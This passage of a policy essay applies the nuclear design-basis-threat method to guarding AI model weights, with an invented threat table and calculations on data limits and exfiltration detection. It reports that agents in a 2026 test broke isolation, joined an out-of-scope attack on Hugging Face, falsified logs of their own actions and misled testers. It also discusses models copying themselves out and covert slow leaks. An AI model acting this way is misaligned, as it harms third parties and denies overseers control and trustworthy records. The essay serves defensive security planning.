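These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not. They use more attributes than the old list and cover insiders whom it excluded. But they pair the same security level with both a team with millions of dollars and a top-tier state, while Thiergart and colleagues consider SL5 necessary against a state's top-priority operations. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attacker. A developer would still have to specify the size of that attacker before anyone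 could design against it.

The policy also excludes some attackers based on who they are. Under a credible industry-wide safety regime, companies and others subject to it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This has some logic, since a thief bound by the same safety rules might do less harm with a stolen model. But, as with the American rule on enemies of the state, staff who notice an intruder can't tell whether the exclusion applies.

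Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links several security levels to dangerous abilities. According to a newsletter article, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the version published in April raised the standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. These are broad categories of attacker, and "well-resourced" could mean a budget of $100,000 or $100 million.

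Google DeepMind also accepts security below its recommended level if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. This makes sense for the public as a whole, because a thief who can't get into one company may rob another. But this test compares companies with each other and not with an attacker, so every developer could meet it even if all of them had weak security.

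The security chapter of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names no outside attacker. It lists measures, including encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and independent audits, and it covers insiders under a separate heading. An auditor could check that the measures exist but could not tell from the chapter whom they should stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about another of the company's policies, called for a discussion of which actors OpenAI planned to be robust against and which it did not. OpenAI may still provide one, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing a new version of that policy.

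*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

### The European security goal

The European Union comes closest to asking for a DBT. Under the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers set a "Security Goal". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that developers have to specify the threat actors their measures are meant to protect against, including insiders. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate measures then depend on that goal. Nuclear security likewise defines the threat before choosing the measures.

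The code asks for "threat actors", so a developer can apparently comply by listing only categories such as criminals and insiders. The developer also writes the list itself, whereas in nuclear security the state does. A developer could therefore reduce the defences it needs by naming amateur hackers but not professional spies.

The code is more specific about insiders. By ASIS International's account, developers have to do four things:

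- check the background of staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights;
- train people to recognise and report insider threats;
- isolate models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out;
- check training data for signs of tampering.

These are prescriptive rules, so the code as a whole resembles what the IAEA calls a combined approach. OpenAI intends its framework to comply with the code, and the framework includes screening, training and isolation. Its public security chapter does not specify OpenAI's outside attackers, though OpenAI may have specified them elsewhere.

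### What developers could borrow

RAND has also studied how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to comply with security standards. It found that such systems need capable institutions, security requirements, compliance checks and enforcement. A DBT would help mainly with the requirements and the checks. Developers could adopt several features of a DBT without waiting for a regulator.

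A developer could begin by replacing labels for attackers with attributes. "Well-resourced non-state actors" might become twelve people with $3 million who can keep working for 500 days. Those figures are guesses, but an engineer can design against them and a critic can argue that they are too low. The developer should also check that the attributes could belong to one real attacker. For example, a gang with $20,000 probably can't pay twelve professionals for a year.

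The IAEA's rule that analysts must ignore existing defences is also useful for AI weights. A company that keeps its weights on an isolated network should still include attacks over the internet in its DBT, because its network setup can change within months. In May, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but in October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

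A design basis threat should have a separate entry for insiders that gives their number, what each can access, and how much authority each has. Anthropic's distinction between people with and without access to systems that process the weights would be a good start. The entry should include contractors and data centre staff, who may not be on the developer's payroll. Authority matters because Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, but a chief executive who could order both to approve would defeat that rule, as a supervisor could at the store with the steel door. Anthropic is therefore right to include the chief executive among the insiders to be restrained.

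A written limit of responsibility would state which attackers the developer has to defeat and who deals with stronger ones. When Anthropic put targeted state programmes out of scope in 2025, it argued that its models would not help them much. That reason for not defending against them stops being valid once a model becomes useful to a state. Thiergart and colleagues are more open about the limits of private defence, and doubt, for example, that companies can vet staff well enough against state attackers without government help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, goes further and proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A DBT could record which of these tasks a public body had accepted.

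Some of the numbers would have to stay secret, as they do in the NRC's documents. Anthropic already publishes a shortened version of its safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. But it gives the full version to all full-time employees, including any insider it should worry about. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the guaranteed readership of its fully unredacted risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees. A DBT annex should probably go to far fewer people, because most staff don't need to know how strong an attacker the defences can withstand.

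Outsiders could judge a secret DBT under an arrangement like the one Anthropic has for its risk reports. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to assess the risk, at least one outside reviewer has to see each part of the report with almost nothing removed. The reviewers then publish their opinion, including whether the omissions were reasonable. New Jersey and Illinois examined the NRC's DBT drafts as outside reviewers.

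#### Testing against the stated attacker

Developers already pay specialists to try to break into their systems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use these penetration tests, and Anthropic (2026) includes insiders and compromised software suppliers in the scenarios it planned for its ASL-3 standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for testers who were "industry-renowned" and had done well in competitions. These criteria describe the testers' reputation, but the result of a test depends on the time and access they are given. A famous team with two weeks and no inside help may fail where an ordinary one with six months and an engineer's password would succeed.

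A developer with a DBT could give its testers the same attributes as the attacker the DBT describes. A test can't last 500 days, so the organisers might start the team inside the network, as if it had already spent a year getting there, and give it the permissions of the DBT's insider. Like the NRC's exercises, such a test would be unrealistic in some ways, and the organisers should record them.

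Numbers would also help in judging whether the defences work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources security should receive and no quantitative threshold for its security measures to meet. Anthropic had expected about 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or related tasks, but a company could reach that share and still have its weights stolen. A target such as stopping the DBT attacker in nine out of ten independent tests would measure protection more directly, although few companies could run enough tests to show that they had met it.

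### An illustrative DBT for stored weights

Suppose a company keeps the weights of one model, totalling 2,000 gigabytes, in a single data centre. It has assessed the threat and wants to write a DBT for the site. The table adapts the IAEA's model form row by row. All the values are invented, and they describe what attackers have, not how they would attack.

| Row in the IAEA form | Row for model weights | Outside group | Insider acting alone |
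|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copying the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage | Tampering with the weights | No | Yes |
| Number | People, including support | 12 | 1 |
| Level of funding | Budget for the operation | $3 million | $5,000 |
| Insider support | Inside help | One active, non-violent insider | Not applicable |
| Tactics | Tactics | Stealth and deception | Stealth and misuse of authority |
| Planning skills | Planning skills | Able to combine computer and physical operations | Knows how colleagues review work |
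| Willingness to kill | Willingness to harm staff | Threats only | No |
| Willingness to die | Willingness to be identified | No | Yes |
| Pathway | Routes | Network, supplier, site entrance | Own login and workplace |
| Type of weapons; explosive | Weapons and explosives | None | None |
| Tools | Portable equipment | Storage devices, hand tools | Storage devices |
| Technical skills | Physical access | Visitor areas; machine hall only through the insider | Offices |
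| Contributing insider (physical) | Insider's role at the site | Data centre technician | None |
| Software tools | Unpublished vulnerabilities | Two | None |
| Expertise | Computer expertise | Professional intruders | Expert in the company's own systems |
| Hardware tools | Computing power and AI agents | 20 rented AI processors, running 100 agents | The company's own agents, within the engineer's permissions |
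| Ability to influence the supply chain | Influence over suppliers | One software supplier; no hardware makers | None |
| Persistence | Duration | 500 days | 90 days |
| Contributing insider (cyber) | Insider's role in computer systems | None | Engineer who can request temporary access to the weights |

Several rows had to change meaning. An attacker would rarely need to die to copy a file, so the company asks whether attackers would accept being identified. The engineer would, perhaps because of a plan to leave the country, so even a perfect record of who opened the files would not be enough of a deterrent. The table includes "threats only" because outsiders can force honest staff to help them, as the Northern Bank robbers did.

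The duration is the time for which the attackers could keep up the operation if the company's monitoring never caught them.

Adding up costs gives a rough check on whether the outside group's attributes fit its budget. Twelve people working for 500 days is about 16.4 years of work, which would cost about $1.64 million at $100,000 a year each. Twenty processors running continuously at $2 an hour each would add $480,000, leaving about $880,000 for the vulnerabilities, the insider and everything else. Two hundred processors would cost $4.8 million, more than the whole budget, so an entry of 200 would be credible only if the group had another source of computing power, such as machines it had broken into.

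The company needs to record why it wrote "No" beside tampering. It might write that the group sells what it steals, has never altered a victim's data, and would make less money from a damaged model. It should also record what would make it reconsider, such as a report that a customer had offered to pay for tampering. The company might also list a state service with 300 people who can alter hardware before delivery, and name the public agency that has agreed to deal with that threat.

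### How much data may leave the site

The company now has to decide how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a physical limit on outgoing data, so that thieves who have defeated every other measure still can't get a full copy out. A lower limit is safer but gets in the way of research. To outlast the attackers, the company needs:

Daily limit < size of the weights ÷ duration of the attack

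Suppose the threat assessment contained two criminal groups, the group of twelve in the table and a group of three that gives up on a target after 100 days. Any limit below 20 gigabytes a day (2,000 ÷ 100) is enough against the group of three, but the limit has to be below 4 gigabytes a day (2,000 ÷ 500) against the group of twelve.

The company's researchers need to send out 10 gigabytes of results a day. An engineer told only to defend against a "criminal group" might picture the group of three and set the limit at 10 gigabytes a day, but the group of twelve could then take the weights out in 200 days. The DBT prevents this mistake by specifying a duration of 500 days, so the engineer has to set the limit below 4 gigabytes a day and find another way to send out the remaining results.

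The calculation is cautious in assuming that thieves could use the whole daily allowance from the first day without anyone noticing. But it leaves out compression, so the limit it gives is too high. If thieves could compress the weights to half their size without spoiling the model, the limit would have to be below 2 gigabytes a day.

Thiergart and colleagues propose sending larger transfers out on encrypted physical media. At this site, that would give the technician in the table a reason to handle storage devices near the weights, so the company would need a second person to check what is on each device and watch it leave the machine hall. Because the DBT lists that technician, the engineer can see the problem before choosing physical media.

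## Which nuclear assumptions fail for model weights

The IAEA's form needed only modest changes to describe the people who might steal from the invented data centre. But nuclear planners also rely on assumptions about theft that aren't on the form, for example that a thief has to come to the site. At least seven of these assumptions weaken or fail when the target is a file.

### A thief has to come to the site

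Because somebody has to carry nuclear material away, the IAEA treats a cyberattack mainly as support for a physical theft. Model weights are data, and a commercial developer usually keeps a copy on machines that answer customers over the internet. Intruders who control such a machine can send the weights out through the same connection, so a cyberattack can accomplish the whole theft. Physical access may instead support the cyberattack. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Somebody would have to get the cable into the building, but the attacker could then send the weights out remotely.

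Remote attackers can also try again. Guards will probably confront a burglar who fails to get through the steel door, but an intruder working from another country can return the next week with a different method. RAND rated how likely a single operation was to succeed, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. In an invented example, an attack with a 5 percent chance of success has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

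A DBT for weights should therefore include the number of attempts the attackers can make. The engineers who use it should also write attack scenarios in which nobody comes near the building.

### A theft leaves something missing

A nuclear operator can weigh its material and compare the result with its records. This check has sometimes failed, but once police recovered the stolen material, nobody could use it in a bomb.

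Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft. Recovering a stolen copy doesn't remove the risk, because the thief may have made others. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

A developer can replace the inventory with a log of everyone who reads the weights, provided that intruders can't edit the log. It can also put a forensic watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found watermarks the most promising of the three defences it compared, because they were cheap and fairly robust. A watermark helps investigators trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the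 model.

Nearly all of the protection therefore has to work before the copy is complete. Interrupting a theft does help the defender more with model weights than with plutonium. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, whereas half of the plutonium that thieves came for is still dangerous in their hands.

### Barriers hold until the guards arrive

Online, the response force is a team of engineers who can disconnect a server, and the delay has to come from isolation and limits on outgoing data. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a cap on the total data leaving the servers is relatively simple to enforce and might keep the weights in even if attackers had completely taken over those servers.

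The cap depends on an accurate estimate of how much data the thieves need to send. The invented company limited outgoing data so that copying its 2,000 gigabytes would take 500 days. Brown and colleagues argue that thieves could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times, because they can repair the damage with further training.

Compression also gives the defender fewer chances to notice the theft. If the chance of detection is the same every day, then:

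Chance of finishing undetected = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days needed

The table applies this formula to the invented site, with a limit of 4 gigabytes a day and a 1 percent chance of detection each day.

| Compression | Data to send | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 500 | 0.7% |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 31 | 73% |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 5 | 95% |

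To make the theft take 500 days again, the company would have to cut its limit to 0.25 gigabytes a day in the second case and 0.04 in the third, but its researchers need 10 gigabytes a day.

The evidence for compressing weights 16 times is better than the evidence for 100 times. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is about 14 times rather than 16. After they retrained it on a tiny fraction of the original amount of data, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. For a model of 70 billion parameters, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which doesn't establish how well a restored model would work.

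No developer can set the cap to zero on a server that answers customers, and thieves could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check on those answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, or seed. A separate, trusted computer can therefore repeat the calculation and check whether the model should have given that answer. Small differences between computer runs still let thieves hide some data. On a model of 30 billion parameters, the check cut the amount they could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what it would be without the check. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. If the thieves could also compress the model to one-sixteenth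 of its size, 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks.

Very slow leaks can still escape such checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a way to test after every answer without letting false alarms accumulate. Some attackers who knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token, or piece of a word, went undetected for 250 responses. That rate may be too slow to steal weights in bulk but fast enough to leak a small secret, such as the key to an encrypted copy of the weights that thieves already have.

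Delay can also protect weights in a way that has no nuclear equivalent. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, a model may have lost its value by the time a thief has spent months or years copying it. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it won't lose its value during any delay a defender could impose. But a model's commercial value will probably fall faster than its danger, because a model that can help people make a weapon today can still help them in two years.

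### States are beyond the operator's duty

A foreign government that stormed a reactor would probably be starting a war, so leaving that attacker to the armed forces makes sense. Stealing weights is espionage, which governments carry out in peacetime and rarely admit. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its cyber forces. It considers planning for high-priority state operations necessary for weight security, even though companies seldom discuss them.

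The government also can't take over the defence of model weights as easily as it can at a nuclear plant. Police can drive to a plant when twelve attackers turn up, but intruders may be in a company's network for years before anyone knows. The company controls the servers, so it will face state hackers first, whoever is legally responsible for the defence.

The developer and the government would do better to divide the work by task than by attacker. The developer could build the isolation and enforce the data limits, while the government vets staff, shares intelligence and helps check hardware. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND says some measures at the highest security levels might be impossible without government help. That report is about research ideas, which are harder to contain than weights, but staff vetting is a problem for both.

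This arrangement assumes that the developer can trust its own government. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets. In those countries, the DBT might need to include the government that wrote it as a potential attacker.

### More attackers make a stronger attack

The number of attackers is a useful measure of their strength in a gunfight. It has also been a fair guide in computer security, because people have had to find the flaws and operate the tools. RAND uses workforce size as one factor in grading attackers, and the SL5 draft describes its attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

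AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) make an attacker's capacity depend less on headcount. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack small simulated company networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. But these networks had no defenders, and the models started with access to them.

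An incident in July 2026 involved real systems and far more agents. OpenAI was running agents through a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents divided up the work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the scale.

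Counting only the people in the invented criminal group would miss most of its available labour. Twelve people working 40 hours a week provide 480 hours, while the group's 100 agents, running continuously, provide 16,800. Even if an agent did only a tenth as much in an hour as a professional, the agents would do three and a half times as much work as the people. But if a flaw takes an expert a month to find and the agents fail at tasks longer than a day, adding more agents may not help. A DBT should therefore include the number of agents, how long they can run and the longest task they complete reliably.

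AI agents also make the check on whether an attacker's attributes can occur together less reliable, because three people with enough computing power might run a large online operation without recruiting anyone. Analysts should check the number of agents against the group's money and computing power, which now limit how many it can run.

An attacker's budget is also an imperfect measure of its capability. RAND notes that a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure can mount another attack for much less than the full cost of developing them, so $3 million may buy a state far more than it buys a gang.

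### Insiders are people

Nuclear operators guard against insiders by checking employees' backgrounds, having them work in pairs and making it likely that thieves will be identified. These measures work because employees have a history that can be checked and could lose their jobs and freedom if caught.

A model that a developer uses for its own research can have the same three advantages as a human insider: access to the company's systems, authority to start programs and detailed knowledge of the code. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that such a model could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company. An outsider might also trick it with hidden instructions, much as a phishing email tricks an employee.

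There is more evidence that models are gaining the abilities needed to steal weights than that they would use them to do so. AISI has found that models' ability to replicate themselves is increasing fast, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The July agents went ahead with the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, which is very different from trying to steal weights.

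The agents looked for ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsification, all small in scale, in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. A developer should therefore keep these records where the model can't alter them.

The two-person rule may fail when one copy of a model approves the work of another, because both may have the same fault. Shared faults also affect whether to plan for one insider or several, since a company that runs 500 copies of a faulty model may have 500 insiders.

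Rinberg and colleagues note that their output check does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. The trusted computer would repeat the calculation, get the same answer and find nothing wrong. A cap on outgoing data would still slow the leak.

In some ways a model is easier to control than an employee. The company can decide exactly which systems it may reach, run it through thousands of tests before granting access, and shut it down at once. The tests are less reassuring if the model can mislead the people who run them, as the July agents tried to do. The DBT should give the model its own entry that lists the number of copies, their permissions, and whether they can communicate with each other.

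### An annual review is fast enough

The IAEA's interval of 12 to 18 months suits threats that change slowly, since a steel door will resist the same drill next year. But online attackers can get a more capable tool the day a company releases a new model.

In February 2026, AISI estimated how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. It measures each task by the time a human expert would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Between two reviews, it would therefore grow by:

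Growth factor = 2^(months between reviews ÷ doubling time in months)

The factor is 2^(12 ÷ 4.7), or about 6, for 12 months and about 14 for 18 months. The table compares these factors with those for two other doubling times that AISI gives.

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
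| AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14.2 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 19.5 times |

Under AISI's test conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of 16 minutes. If a DBT were based on that figure, models advancing at the February rate would be able to handle tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and nearly four hours after 18 months.

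Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the February trend. AISI doesn't know whether this is a new trend or a single jump. It could no longer measure the models precisely because they did so well on its longest tasks, and it had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

A model that can complete tasks six times as long will not necessarily steal six times as many models, because AISI's tasks are self-contained and a real company has people trying to stop the intruder. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws, and AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. The calculation is therefore a reason to check a DBT more often, but it does not show by how much to scale the attacker attributes in it.

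A developer could instead review its DBT whenever capabilities pass a preset level. Suppose the invented company's DBT assumes agents that can reliably complete eight-hour tasks. As soon as any model completes 16-hour tasks, the company might start a review and lower its outgoing data limit until the review ends. This would work like the IAEA's early reviews and elevated threat levels, except that a test result would trigger the response, so the company wouldn't have to wait for an attack.

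The trigger should not depend on product launches. AISI reported on one version of Mythos Preview and later got its record result on the network attacks from a newer version, so a developer that waited for a new product name would have missed the change.

Capability triggers depend on tests that can still measure the best models, and a developer that runs its own tests can delay a review by delaying the test. They also miss changes outside the model, such as a foreign intelligence service becoming interested in the company or a rise in bribery. A fixed review every few months wouldn't depend on tests and would catch some of these changes. Either kind of review is useful only if the company can then change its defences quickly, which is easier with a data limit than with a new building.

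### The case for keeping the nuclear method

Defenders of the nuclear method could fairly reply that the contrast is too sharp, because nuclear sites also hold things that a thief can copy without removing the original, such as security plans. The rules that keep American security plans on standalone computers are a closer model for protecting weights than the fences around plutonium.

The IAEA's list of attributes also covers more than armed raids, including persistence and influence over staff. Under the guide, analysts should also consider hardware or software altered before delivery. An analyst who used the whole list would have most of what they need to describe a patient online thief.

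Human skill and access still matter. AISI gave its models a way into the networks, and the thieves that Brown and colleagues describe already control a server and can read the weights. Getting that access may take a bribe, blackmail or a spy who applies for a job, all of which RAND lists as routes to the weights. The specialists who contributed to RAND's report on algorithmic insights rated human intelligence threats highly feasible for attackers at every level. Intelligence services have spent decades learning to recruit people, and a gang can't gain that experience by renting more processors.

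The evidence for replacing some assumptions is stronger than for others. Because of what a file is, it can leave over a network and nobody can recall every copy. But the claim that agents can replace a large team of skilled people is based on tests on undefended networks and one unusual incident, so a DBT should list agents in addition to people.

### Who would write it?

Unlike the public bodies that set a nuclear DBT, an AI developer has no intelligence service to draw on. It has its own network logs and can buy reports from security companies, but it lacks most of what a state knows about other states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a DBT based on published attacks would underestimate the strongest attackers.

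RAND tried to fill the gap by interviewing 32 experts, six of them government specialists in information security. Their views on weaker attackers were fairly close, but they disagreed more about the most capable ones. A developer most needs help with those attackers, and a company defining the threat alone would have the most freedom there to choose a convenient answer.

Leaving the task to each company also puts the public at risk, because if one security team underestimates the attacker, the resulting theft may harm the public as much as the company. RAND therefore wants companies and governments to share an understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. The European code requires developers to name the attackers they plan for, but developers choose which ones.

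Most countries have no regulator responsible for setting a design basis threat for model weights. AISI has some of the knowledge needed, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. AISI measures what models can do, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice for businesses, but neither obliges a developer to defeat a particular attacker. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign that the US government would force companies to act.

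A government could bring the right people together without creating a large new agency. An institute like AISI could describe what AI agents can do, an intelligence service could describe foreign states, and developers could comment on cost and feasibility. The intelligence service might hold back some details, especially about software flaws it uses itself. One public body would still need the legal power to settle the text of the design basis threat and to reject a security plan that fell short of it. Otherwise, a developer that found the attacker too expensive to defeat could plan for a weaker one.
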